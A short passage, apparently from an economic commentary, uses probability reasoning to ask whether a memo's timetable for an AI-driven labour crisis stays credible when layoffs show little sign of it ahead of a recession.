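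Someone who thinks AI's effects arrive suddenly, with little warning in the labour market, would use more similar odds for the two cases and change their estimate less. If the odds were equal, the probability would stay at 12%. These inputs are guesses, but they make the disagreement clearer. Anyone who still gives the memo's timetable the same chance as in February must believe that a crisis this large would barely show up in layoffs a few months before the recession.
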